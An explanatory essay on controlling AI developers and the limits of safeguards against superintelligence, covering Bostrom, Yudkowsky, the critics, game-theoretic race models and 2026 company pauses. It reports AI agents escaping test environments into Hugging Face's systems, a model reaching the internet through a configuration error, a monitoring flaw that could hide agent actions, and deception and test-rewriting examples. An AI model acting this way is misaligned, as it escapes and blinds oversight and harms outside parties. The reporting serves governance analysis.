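# Controlling the world's AI developers, and the limits of safeguards against superintelligence

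## The two problems and how they depend on each other

Research on controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) falls into two fields, each with a central open problem. AI governance researchers study the companies and states that build the technology, and the rules that might bind them. They worry that the many developers able to build increasingly dangerous AI are hard to restrain as a group. AI safety researchers study the technology itself and how to make it behave as its builders intend. They worry that even a careful team's safeguards may not hold against a system much more capable than its designers.

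### Models, chips and developers

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or other data and outputs a prediction, such as the next word of a reply or the next command to type on a computer. Many billions of numbers, called the model weights, determine its output for each input. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far off each prediction is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In later stages, developers give the model tasks instead of examples and strengthen whatever behaviour led to success. This arithmetic requires specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of them or more.

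Developers choose the data, tasks and rewards used to train such a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out what they have made. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, so a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of the whole training run. Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

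A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the best current capability. In late 2026 the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Xiaomi in China. The Chinese developers trail the American leaders in capability and publish the weights of many of their models. "Near" has no agreed measure, and a looser definition would add more developers to the list.

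The evidence about the best models' abilities is uneven. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic said he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model. Nobody had verified the proof when the article appeared. But in two case studies from August 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could not yet do open-ended AI research, according to *At a glance*, an index of essays by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor call this early evidence, and developers have released stronger models since.

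Superintelligence means AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Researchers propose two kinds of safeguards for it, alignment and containment. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. Containment means limiting what a system can reach or affect, whatever its goals. For example, if a developer asks for a program that passes a set of tests, a well-aligned model writes a program that works, while a badly aligned one might rewrite the tests so that anything passes. The developer could prevent this through containment, by denying the model access to the test files.

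### Why each problem makes the other worse

If safeguards were reliable, the world could tolerate many developers, since each newcomer could install the same ones. If developers were few and restrained, unreliable safeguards would be less alarming, because researchers would have time to improve them before anyone had to depend on them. The dangerous case is when neither condition holds. Developers then hurry because their rivals do, and they can easily save time by testing less.

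Neither remedy is as simple as this suggests. A safeguard protects only where somebody installs it, and the least careful developer will be tempted to leave it out if it costs money or slows the product down. Successful alignment would itself be dangerous if the system faithfully served a government or sect bent on mass killing. The extra time gained through restraint helps only if researchers can learn what they need from the weaker systems that exist in the meantime, and it is far from obvious that they can.

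In most industries, two imperfect protections would be enough, because people can learn from failures. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and manufacturers fix the next aircraft. The people most worried about superintelligence think this approach would fail, because a system capable enough to escape human control might also be capable enough to prevent anyone from regaining it. A single failure by one developer would then be enough to cause a permanent loss of control, however good the other developers' records were. This argument depends on the loss of control being irreversible. Critics dispute that premise, and also that superintelligence is coming at all.

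### Bostrom's urn and Yudkowsky's time limit

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, made the best-known case for worrying about safeguards in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that high intelligence can serve almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not be benevolent. He also argued that almost any goal would give a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. A system with a badly chosen goal could therefore come into conflict with people even if it had no malice towards them.

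Five years later, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) addressed the other problem, for technology in general. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and the world's actors have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defined devastation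 as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when he wrote. He thought it was luck that bombs turned out to be so hard to make. For AI, the question is whether advanced chips are more like plutonium or glass. Today's largest training runs need equipment that few can buy, which makes chips look more like plutonium, but better methods keep lowering the amount of computation that a given capability requires. Bostrom called the truth of the hypothesis an open question and thought it unreasonable to be at all confident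 that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply doom, because the world might leave the default condition, but he thought that a general ability to do so would take far more policing and global governance than exist now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), joined the two problems into a single argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he first published in 2022. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) He accepted that alignment is possible in principle and thought that human scientists would manage it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. In his view, it is lethal in practice because developers have limited time and must succeed on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone if its alignment has failed.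 Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but some faults may appear only above the dangerous level, and a system that had learned to look aligned in order to deceive its programmers would pass the tests meant to catch it. His standard for success is low, since he would accept a powerful, useful system with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The time limit comes from the number of developers. Yudkowsky argued that GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to, even if the leader holds back. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, because actors with less computing power would eventually reach the same capability, unless progress in both computer hardware and software halted completely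 worldwide. Building only weak, safe systems also fails, because it doesn't stop someone else from building a strong one.

From this he concluded that the first developer to align a powerful system would have to use it for a "pivotal" act, one drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned system. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, which he offered as a rough gauge of the power required and said he did not actually advocate. In this argument, stopping other developers depends on solving alignment, because it takes a very powerful AI, which nobody can use safely until alignment is solved.

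The deadline is the weakest part of this argument, because the MIRI list gives two years and five actors without deriving either figure. A gap of ten years between the leader and the rest would leave much more time for politics. The argument also moves too quickly to a pivotal act. A worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would be extraordinarily hard to bring about, but governments could attempt it by treaty and inspection, without any superhuman machine. The claim about restraint holds despite both objections, because if a leader stops alone and nothing else changes, others catch up.

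### Critics of the premise

Some critics deny that there is any superintelligence to prepare for. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) wrote that nobody knows how to create such machines or whether they are possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors that then do the same, as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. Jerry Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford University, thinks more highly of the technology but is even less alarmed. He has suggested that something like AGI may already be here, but in an interview by Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* (2026), he likened the risk of human extinction through AI to that of an alien invasion.

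People inside the industry have said the opposite with equal confidence. Common Dreams quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity may lose control of it. It also reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. These are personal judgements, and comparing Wang's with Newport's does little to show who is right.

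Narayanan and Kapoor made a deeper objection, which does not require AI progress to stall. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they accepted that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but argued that what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. People have always gained power through tools. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Since AI will be one of people's tools, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people working with AI.

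Narayanan and Kapoor argue that control is lost in two steps. Growing capability first has to turn into power, and that power then has to escape human direction. People who believe in superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first step instead. A system has power only where people have connected it to something and given it authority, so they would intervene at deployment, when organisations put AI to use.

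Narayanan and Kapoor argued that deployment is slow and that this gives institutions time. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show large gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign the whole layout of production around it. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because their makers could not let them learn by crashing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

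Nor does control have to mean either a perfectly aligned machine or a person who approves each of its actions. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists many methods in between, most of them borrowed from older branches of engineering:

- auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards;
- monitors can watch it at work and call in a person when something looks wrong;
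- circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a set threshold;
- under the rule of "least privilege", operators give it access only to what the task needs;
- designers can make its actions reversible;
- simpler and more dependable AI systems can oversee more capable ones.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they went further and wrote that control without alignment is possible and does not even seem particularly hard. They argued that self-improvement does not change this, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, in laws, permissions and physical facts that a better technical design would not remove. They also conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement.

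One reply is that slow change can still be unfamiliar in kind. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), granted that the labour market of 2035 will probably still be recognisable, but thought this missed the question of whether AI will alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. A different reply matters more for the two problems here. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. But in 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of their test environments and reached other people's computers before any customer was involved. This counts against placing the risks only in deployment, but it weakens the rest of their case less, since tighter permissions and better monitoring, the ordinary measures they recommend, are a natural response to such an escape.

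Limits outside an AI system also hold only as long as people maintain them. This raises a milder form of the problem of many developers, because a company under pressure from its rivals might widen the system's permissions or switch off its monitors. Narayanan and Kapoor think that companies will usually keep the limits in place, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that regulation can deal with the rest. Races to the bottom on safety were common in meatpacking, mining, steamboats and early aviation, and they ended once regulators made companies bear the cost of their accidents. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race, since the harm from careless adoption falls mainly on the country responsible, as it does with nuclear power.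 The comparison with nuclear power assumes that accidents have limited reach, which Yudkowsky denies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and they admit that social media went differently from cars and aircraft, as rivalry between the platforms continued, regulators were slow, and researchers still disagree about which harms to blame on the product.

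## A model of developers racing each other

Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to stop races to the bottom on safety. A formal model can show how such a race might start among developers who all understand the danger. Much later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016.

### How a lead pays for safety

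In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. These probabilities depend only on the winner's precautions, because the race ends with the first AI.

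A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The range μ controls how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that cutting precautions gains them little. When it is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more able one. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

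With public information, every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

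If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If it chose 0.8, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and would prefer that to the 0.4 it gets by letting the leader win. At 0.6, both options are worth 0.3 to the second team, so it has no reason to overtake. If enmity is 1 and the lead is the same, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent.

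The most capable team wins in this equilibrium, as it would if every team took full precautions, so the teams give up safety without changing who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff before anyone knows who is ahead: S/n + (1 − e)S(n − 1)/n, where S is the average safety of the winner. For five teams with μ = 1 and e = 0.5, S is 0.33 and each team's expected payoff is about 0.2. It would be 0.6 if every team took full precautions.

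### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

Additional teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the lead. The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε/n, since the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weak teams take the risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

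| Setting | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows μ or e for real developers, so only the direction of the changes is informative. Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every case here, but it can lower the risk when ability matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five, because a weak, risk-taking team is less likely to win against more competitors.

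The paper's best-known result is that information is dangerous. Teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, but the summary claim that danger rises the more teams know is too strong. In the lower half of the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge for low μ and low enmity. Their practical advice, to encourage teams to merge and build trust between those that remain, relies more on the other parameters.

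### When the most optimistic developer decides

All the teams in the race model agree on how much danger remains at a given level of safety. Real developers disagree about this, and their disagreement would be a problem even if nobody wanted to win. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers actors who care only about the common good. Each can take a certain step alone, and does so if its imperfect estimate of the step's value is positive. A harmful step therefore happens if even one actor overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial, even when the average estimate is accurate.

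Suppose the true value of an act is −1 and each actor's estimate has a standard error of 1, with errors following a bell curve. A single actor wrongly judges the act good 16 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one of five actors does so 58 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten does so 82 per cent of the time. One historical example is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced them, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits "could do little harm".

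Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which actors make themselves less likely to act alone. They could hold a majority vote or defer to an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on guidelines. Actors who cannot confer can still require a higher estimate of the action's value before they act. In one version of the calculation, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If four actors all use a threshold of 1, the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful step in the example above falls from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent.

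The same problem arises in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because the most pessimistic actor can then block something good. A permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can do this with a veto, and an AI agreement that required every developer's signature would have the same weakness.

An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that history does not support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that this may be true, since dissidents acting alone produced much of what people now count as progress, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. They replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so some unilateral action compensated for this. The historical objection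 has less force for a mistake that could end civilisation, because nobody could look back on it afterwards. The assumption that developers' errors are independent is more doubtful. AI developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so ten of them provide far fewer than ten separate judgements.

### The weakest-link sum

Accidents follow the same formula as mistaken judgements. If each of n developers has a probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and their failures are independent, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 per cent, this is about 10 per cent for five developers and 33 per cent for twenty. If five developers ran the same yearly risk for ten years, the probability would rise to 64 per cent. This calculation includes the risk from every developer's system, whereas the race model includes only the risk from the winner's.

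Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers use similar training methods and could all miss the same fault. In the extreme case, either every system fails or none does, and the yearly chance stays at 2 per cent however many developers there are. If half of each developer's risk comes from a common fault, twenty developers have a combined risk of about 19 per cent. Correlation lowers the combined risk. It also makes removing a few developers less effective, and a repair that every developer adopts more effective.

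When some developers are less careful than others, most of the total risk can come from one of them. Suppose that four developers each have a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent and a fifth has a risk of 8 per cent. The average is still 2 per cent and the total is still about 10 per cent. If the four careful developers eliminated their risk, 8 per cent would remain, but if the fifth matched the others, the total would fall to 2.5 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. That count includes projects far from the frontier, so it overstates the number that could cause a disaster soon.

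### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

How far the risks overlap also affects whether developers want to race. People often describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, tested this description with a simple game. Each of two developers decides whether to launch a process of recursive self-improvement. A launch is worth 1 to whoever makes it and does expected damage r to both. If the dangers are separate, two launches do damage of 2r to each side. If there is one shared danger, such that either every such process ends in catastrophe or none does, the second launch adds no damage. One developer's payoffs are then as follows:

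| Own choice | Rival's choice | Separate dangers, r = 3/4 | One shared danger, r = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Launch | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Launch | Hold back | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Hold back | Launch | −3/4 | −3/2 |
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The column for separate dangers is a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both developers gain even if both launch. Above 1, a launch harms the developer who makes it more than it benefits them, so each should hold back whatever the other does.

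With one shared danger and r above 1, the game is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Holding back is best if the rival holds back, but once the rival launches, a second launch adds no danger and still brings the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who both like candles and whose house may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone, but if the neighbour is lighting them anyway, abstaining won't save the house. The outcomes where both light candles and where both abstain are each stable, and the tenants can reach the safe one if each is confident that the other will abstain. Conitzer thinks the real situation probably lies between separate and shared dangers.

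In the shared-danger game, holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival also holds back is at least 1/r. That threshold is 67 per cent at r = 3/2 but only 10 per cent at r = 10, so developers who believe the danger is great need little trust in each other. Assurance is harder with more developers, since any one of them can set off the shared disaster. With five developers and r = 3/2, each would have to be about 90 per cent sure that each of the other four would hold back.

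This solution depends on what developers believe, because one who puts r below 1 will launch no matter what the others promise. The unilateralist's curse therefore returns in a game that assurance might otherwise solve, since the developer with the lowest estimate of the danger can be the one who starts.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a similar result for two states that choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that the authors based on expert surveys. The cost of catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give three ranges:

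- if C is below about 1.6, both states race;
- if C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause;
- if C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

These boundaries are lower when losing is less harmful. If the winner's advantage is 70 per cent of the maximum, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate the gains from winning, and that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too.

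A large lead creates another problem, because the laggard may prefer to race when a strong leader pauses and C is low enough. For example, cutting corners can raise a laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". They also expect additional players to shrink the range in which a pause is rational. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

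*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, the winner takes almost everything. A greater risk of catastrophe deters no one and widens the "suicide region", the paper's term for the conditions under which players deploy early even though they expect to lose by doing so. The disagreement depends largely on whether waiting can prevent the catastrophe. If a disaster would hit both sides even when one of them waits, neither has a reason to wait, unless its waiting makes the other wait too.

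### Repeated play and detection

In a single round, developers can't respond to what their rivals have done. Real developers choose repeatedly, and outsiders may catch the careless ones. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a race takes many rounds, precautions cost money and slow developers down, and the disaster harms only the developer who skips them. That last assumption fits a faulty product better than a superintelligence, whose failure would also hurt careful developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers discover a developer's carelessness and reject its product. Developers share the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless one that moves twice as fast as its only rival takes two thirds of the market instead of half. A one-in-four chance of exposure would bring its expected share back to half. The chance would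 have to be somewhat higher to also offset the money it saves by skipping precautions.

Rivals can also enforce restraint themselves. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of the safety research. If the hazard is low, the firms race, and if it is high, constant racing is no longer stable. In between, both racing and "pacing" (keeping level with safety research) are stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down alone. Both firms would do better if both paced, and each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would also change the payoffs.

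Such a threat works only if firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh found that when a firm's capability stays hidden until it deploys a model, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. In part of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if that delay is short. This qualifies the earlier warning about information, because firms that compete over many rounds can use knowledge of a rival's capability to detect cheating, while in a single round it mainly shows a team how much safety it must give up to win.

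There is a little evidence that people reciprocate in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players based their choices on their opponent's earlier ones, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The game was simplified, and players had no lawyers, customers or regulators to consider, as a company would.

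In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much faster competing developers go than they would under a common limit. In his baseline, three developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The limit that would maximise their joint payoff lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 per cent. With two developers racing, the risk is 53 per cent, and with four or five it is 81 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that the model would reproduce that speed.

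The incentives behind these figures are more informative than the figures themselves. A developer that slows down gives up some of its chance of winning but counts only its own share of the harm it prevents. In Gan's baseline, a racing developer would accept another month of delay only if the month removed 33 times as much risk as the group would require. If one developer adopts the common limit alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than if the limit bound everyone. A voluntary promise by all of them would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep such a promise under some conditions because they watch each other and respond, whereas in Gan's model each developer chooses one pace and keeps to it.

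## Company pledges, pauses and the laws in force

Anthropic once promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, for reasons similar to the logic of the race models. A few months later, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work, although no agreement with rivals required it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

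The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic first published in September 2023. The policy was made up of if-then commitments, such as a requirement that Anthropic adopt stricter safeguards if a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic defined the safeguards for near-term models in detail but left those for later models largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

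The policy led Anthropic to build classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, to meet the requirements of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025. In the same month, it narrowed the level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, because it thought such theft would add little to the risks in question. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version.

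Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy in version 3.0. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. By the time slower laboratory studies were complete, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The research institute RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

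Anthropic added an argument about competition to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. But it acknowledged in the policy that the situation it described had not yet arisen. Version 3.0 is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expected competition to do to its promise, since it gave the promise up before having to keep it while rivals carried on.

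Anthropic kept a conditional promise to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. It applies in two situations:

- if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead;
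- if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A close race against even one careless rival fits neither description, and it is the most dangerous case in the race model. Anthropic's willingness to wait when others are careful resembles Conitzer's assurance game, though the conditions are demanding. The company expects that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in, and will then have to use its judgement. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, still has an appendix on competitors.

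Version 3.0 lets outsiders see more of Anthropic's reasoning than before. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and in some circumstances it must appoint outside reviewers who publish their disagreements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, also found that the company had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

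Critics were more concerned about trust. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. A participant in an online discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but its own changelog for October 2024 describes a "commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which supports the critics' view that it had made a promise.

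### The pauses of July to September

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing all research-cluster jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It assessed each job individually before letting it resume.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a further pause, which OpenAI announced in August. For two weeks the company halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August by its own later account. The reasons were the break-in and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in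 the company's safety framework.

OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays in its frontier research. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20 per cent to the computation it covered. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes a statement from the company that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

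Anthropic also announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's broadest pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company suspended training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after making repairs, according to the company's statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

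Outsiders could check very little of this as it happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, so a rival relying on the announcement would have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in force. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. The mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model depends on quick detection, and three weeks is a long delay in an industry that releases new models every month.

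Anthropic's summer pause overlapped with OpenAI's, but each company paused after failures in its own tests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's broadest pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

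### Proposals to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown on 12 September. He called it "pacing the frontier", the title of a letter that AI company employees had published in July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had changed his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and he had seen from the Hugging Face break-in what a more capable group of agents with the same faults might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

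Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show how a dangerous model might fail. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believed even an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This is an answer to Yudkowsky, who doubted that developers could learn enough from weaker systems. However, Amodei did not show that the faults of today's models are the ones that will matter later.

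He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, to check whether it was keeping its commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

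Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the proposal. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not address the risks during testing, which is when the agents broke into Hugging Face. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

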